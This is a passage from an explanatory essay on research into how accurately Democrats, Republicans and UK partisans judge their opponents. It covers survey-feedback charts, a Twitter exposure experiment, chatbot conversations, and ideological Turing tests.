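Survey figures summarise the answers of many opponents, so readers don't have to generalise from one. Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, tested different ways of presenting such figures. In March 2025, 239 Democrats and 244 Republicans estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly a typical member of the other party supported ten violent or undemocratic actions. Democrats overestimated Republicans' support by about 41 points for the violent actions and 46 for the undemocratic ones. Republicans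 overestimated Democrats' support by 25 and 32 points.

The "true" figures came from a survey in June 2022, so changes in opinion since then could account for some of the error. A Republican administration had also taken office in January 2025, and some Democrats cited its actions as a reason to doubt that Republicans were so moderate.

Most participants then saw charts comparing their estimates with the survey's averages. Some of the charts also showed the range containing 75% of the responses, or a dot for every response. When the researchers later asked these participants about five of the actions again, their average estimates had fallen by 13 points for violence and 38 points for undemocratic practices. The estimates were almost exactly right for undemocratic practices, but still 17 points too high for violence.

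However, the researchers asked participants to recall the average in the chart, not to say what they now believed. Someone who thought the survey was worthless could still remember its results. Participants whose first estimates had been furthest from the survey's figures trusted those figures least. Democrats with large errors were especially likely to doubt that the survey represented Republicans' true views.

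Some distrust of surprising figures is reasonable, but a few participants went further and accused their opponents of lying. One wrote, "I believe the Republicans lied on their surveys", and argued that Republicans hid their hatred to avoid being shunned. Someone who thinks this way treats opponents' moderate answers as noise rather than as evidence of their beliefs. Only 16 of 464 written comments accused the survey's respondents of dishonesty, but the researchers had asked participants to summarise the charts, so others may have suspected the same without saying so.

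Another Democrat suspected that the Republicans who frightened them most don't take surveys, which would make the sample unrepresentative. Explaining how the researchers chose the respondents might resolve this doubt, but it would not persuade somebody who thinks the respondents lied.

Participants also overestimated how many opponents held extreme views. Their estimates of the share of responses above 50 were too high by an average of 21 points for violence and 28 for undemocratic practices. People who had seen a dot for every response were not clearly more accurate than people who had seen only the average. Part of this error may reflect a general tendency to overestimate small proportions, but the results suggest that people can learn what the typical opponent thinks without learning how rare extremists are.

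### A month of opposing tweets

Outside experiments like these, people often hear from the other side through politicians and commentators. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, studied Americans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered randomly chosen Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the other side.

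Republicans who received the offer, whether or not they accepted it, became more conservative on policy by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.008). The estimated effect was 0.60 points for the 53 who correctly answered every question about the messages. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

Bail and colleagues measured participants' own policy views, not their beliefs about the other party. Their experiment therefore didn't test whether hearing from opponents corrects those beliefs, though many people take the results as evidence that it makes matters worse. A Republican could have become more conservative and also learned a lot about what liberal politicians think, though not necessarily about ordinary Democrats, who tend to be less extreme. The researchers also could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more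 political content in general.

Lira Luttges and colleagues describe a later experiment by Saveski and colleagues, who replaced people's Twitter feeds with feeds that leaned the other way. Participants did not report understanding the other side any better. But self-reports are weak evidence of whether their understanding improved, since the couples who asked each other questions became more accurate without becoming noticeably more confident.

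### Accuracy and warmth

People can come to like their opponents more without judging them more accurately. After talking to the chatbot about the environment, participants rated the other party 4.3 points higher on a scale of warmth from 0 to 100. Democrats whose accuracy improved more also tended to warm more to Republicans (r = 0.22). Republicans also felt warmer on average, but the change was unrelated to how much their accuracy improved. They may have enjoyed a friendly conversation, or learned something that the six statements did not cover.

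The evidence that talking to the other side increases warmth is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. In an experiment with 679 Democrats, those who talked to a Republican chatbot then rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among those who discussed cats and dogs or played a video game.

Most of this warmth does not last. In a later study of 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by almost 10 points compared with a control group, but a week later the difference was about one point and no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not report whether the gains in accuracy lasted. Those gains might outlast the warmth if people remember a surprising fact about Republicans for longer than a pleasant conversation.

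Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents may also have little effect on their own political attitudes. In the experiment with charts, people who saw the other party's averages, with or without the dots, expressed about three to six points less support for violence and undemocratic practices than a control group. Markant and colleagues report that a similar effect in an earlier study by James Druckman disappeared when participants also read that surveys are uncertain. Other researchers have found no effect on support for undemocratic practices. People may have accepted the information without changing their own views, as with other factual corrections.

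### Imitating the other side

Another way to measure how well people understand their opponents is an ideological Turing test, in which they try to state the opposing view as clearly and persuasively as those who hold it. According to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011 and based it on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Matuschak's note, also called *Ideological Turing test*, quotes the remark that prompted the proposal, in which the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain the conservative view coherently because they listened to conservatives.

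Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment on Americans. The researchers randomly assigned 902 people to complete either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because" in at least 100 words, so about half of them had to pretend. Writers could earn a bonus by convincing most readers. Another 746 people each judged whether 16 statements were real or fake, and earned more for correct answers.

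Readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fakes, even when the statements were supposedly from their own party. They also thought the fake writers sounded as partisan as the real ones. If the writers had pictured their opponents only as crude caricatures, readers should have spotted more of the fakes. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did.

The test was fairly easy to pass, though. Writers could rely on well-known party positions, and readers could not ask questions, unlike in Turing's original test. Readers were also too willing to accept statements as real, and were no better at spotting people posing as members of their own party than people posing as members of the other. One computer model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the imitations differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

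People can also pass the test while being badly wrong about how common a view is, because passing only requires knowing what an opponent might say. Suppose a Republican pretends to be a Democrat who thinks most police officers are bad people. Some Democrats do think this, so the imitation could be convincing. But the same Republican might greatly overestimate how many Democrats agree, as the most right-wing people in More in Common's survey did. Good imitations are therefore consistent with the large errors found in surveys.

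In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom for reasons instead of whole statements. On each of three subjects, 200 people gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might offer. Other participants rated their agreement with each reason from 1 to 7, without knowing which side had written it. The table shows the average ratings given by each group in the first column.

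| Group | Reasons written by the group itself | Reasons written by its opponents |
|--|--|--|
| Supporters of leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| Supporters of remaining in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 |
| Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 |
| Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 |

People agreed almost as much with their opponents' imitations as with their own side's reasons, except on vaccines, where the gap was wider. An imitation passed the researchers' test if it was rated at least as high as the average genuine reason, with that average rounded to the nearest whole number. Between 54% and 71% of imitations passed, depending on the subject and side. Some genuine reasons would also fail this test, so a failed imitation doesn't necessarily mean that its writer misunderstood the other side.

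Before raters saw the reasons, the researchers had put them into the first person and removed insults, which made the imitations more convincing. One participant had called vaccine opponents "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, but raters saw only the claim about becoming magnetic. The results therefore show how well people knew their opponents' reasons, but not whether they could state them respectfully.

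People who passed the Ideological Turing Test also tended to think slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of them disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used the test to try to reduce hostility. They asked 203 people to defend their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. Less hostility afterward would not show that participants had become more accurate about their opponents.

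Brand and colleagues found that people who talked to opponents more often were no better at imitating them on any of the three subjects, and were slightly worse on vaccines. The researchers had expected them to be better, as they should be if Krugman was right that people can state an opposing view because they listen to those who hold it. In the American experiment, the political makeup of writers' social circles also made little or no difference.

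These comparisons do not show that conversation is useless, because the people who argue most with opponents may be the most committed to their own side. But people can learn the other side's main arguments from the news without talking to an opponent. To learn how common each view is, they would need to hear from a representative sample of opponents or see a survey they trust. People can learn from feedback which sources are reliable about facts, but they rarely find out whether an opponent who sounded moderate was sincere or typical.
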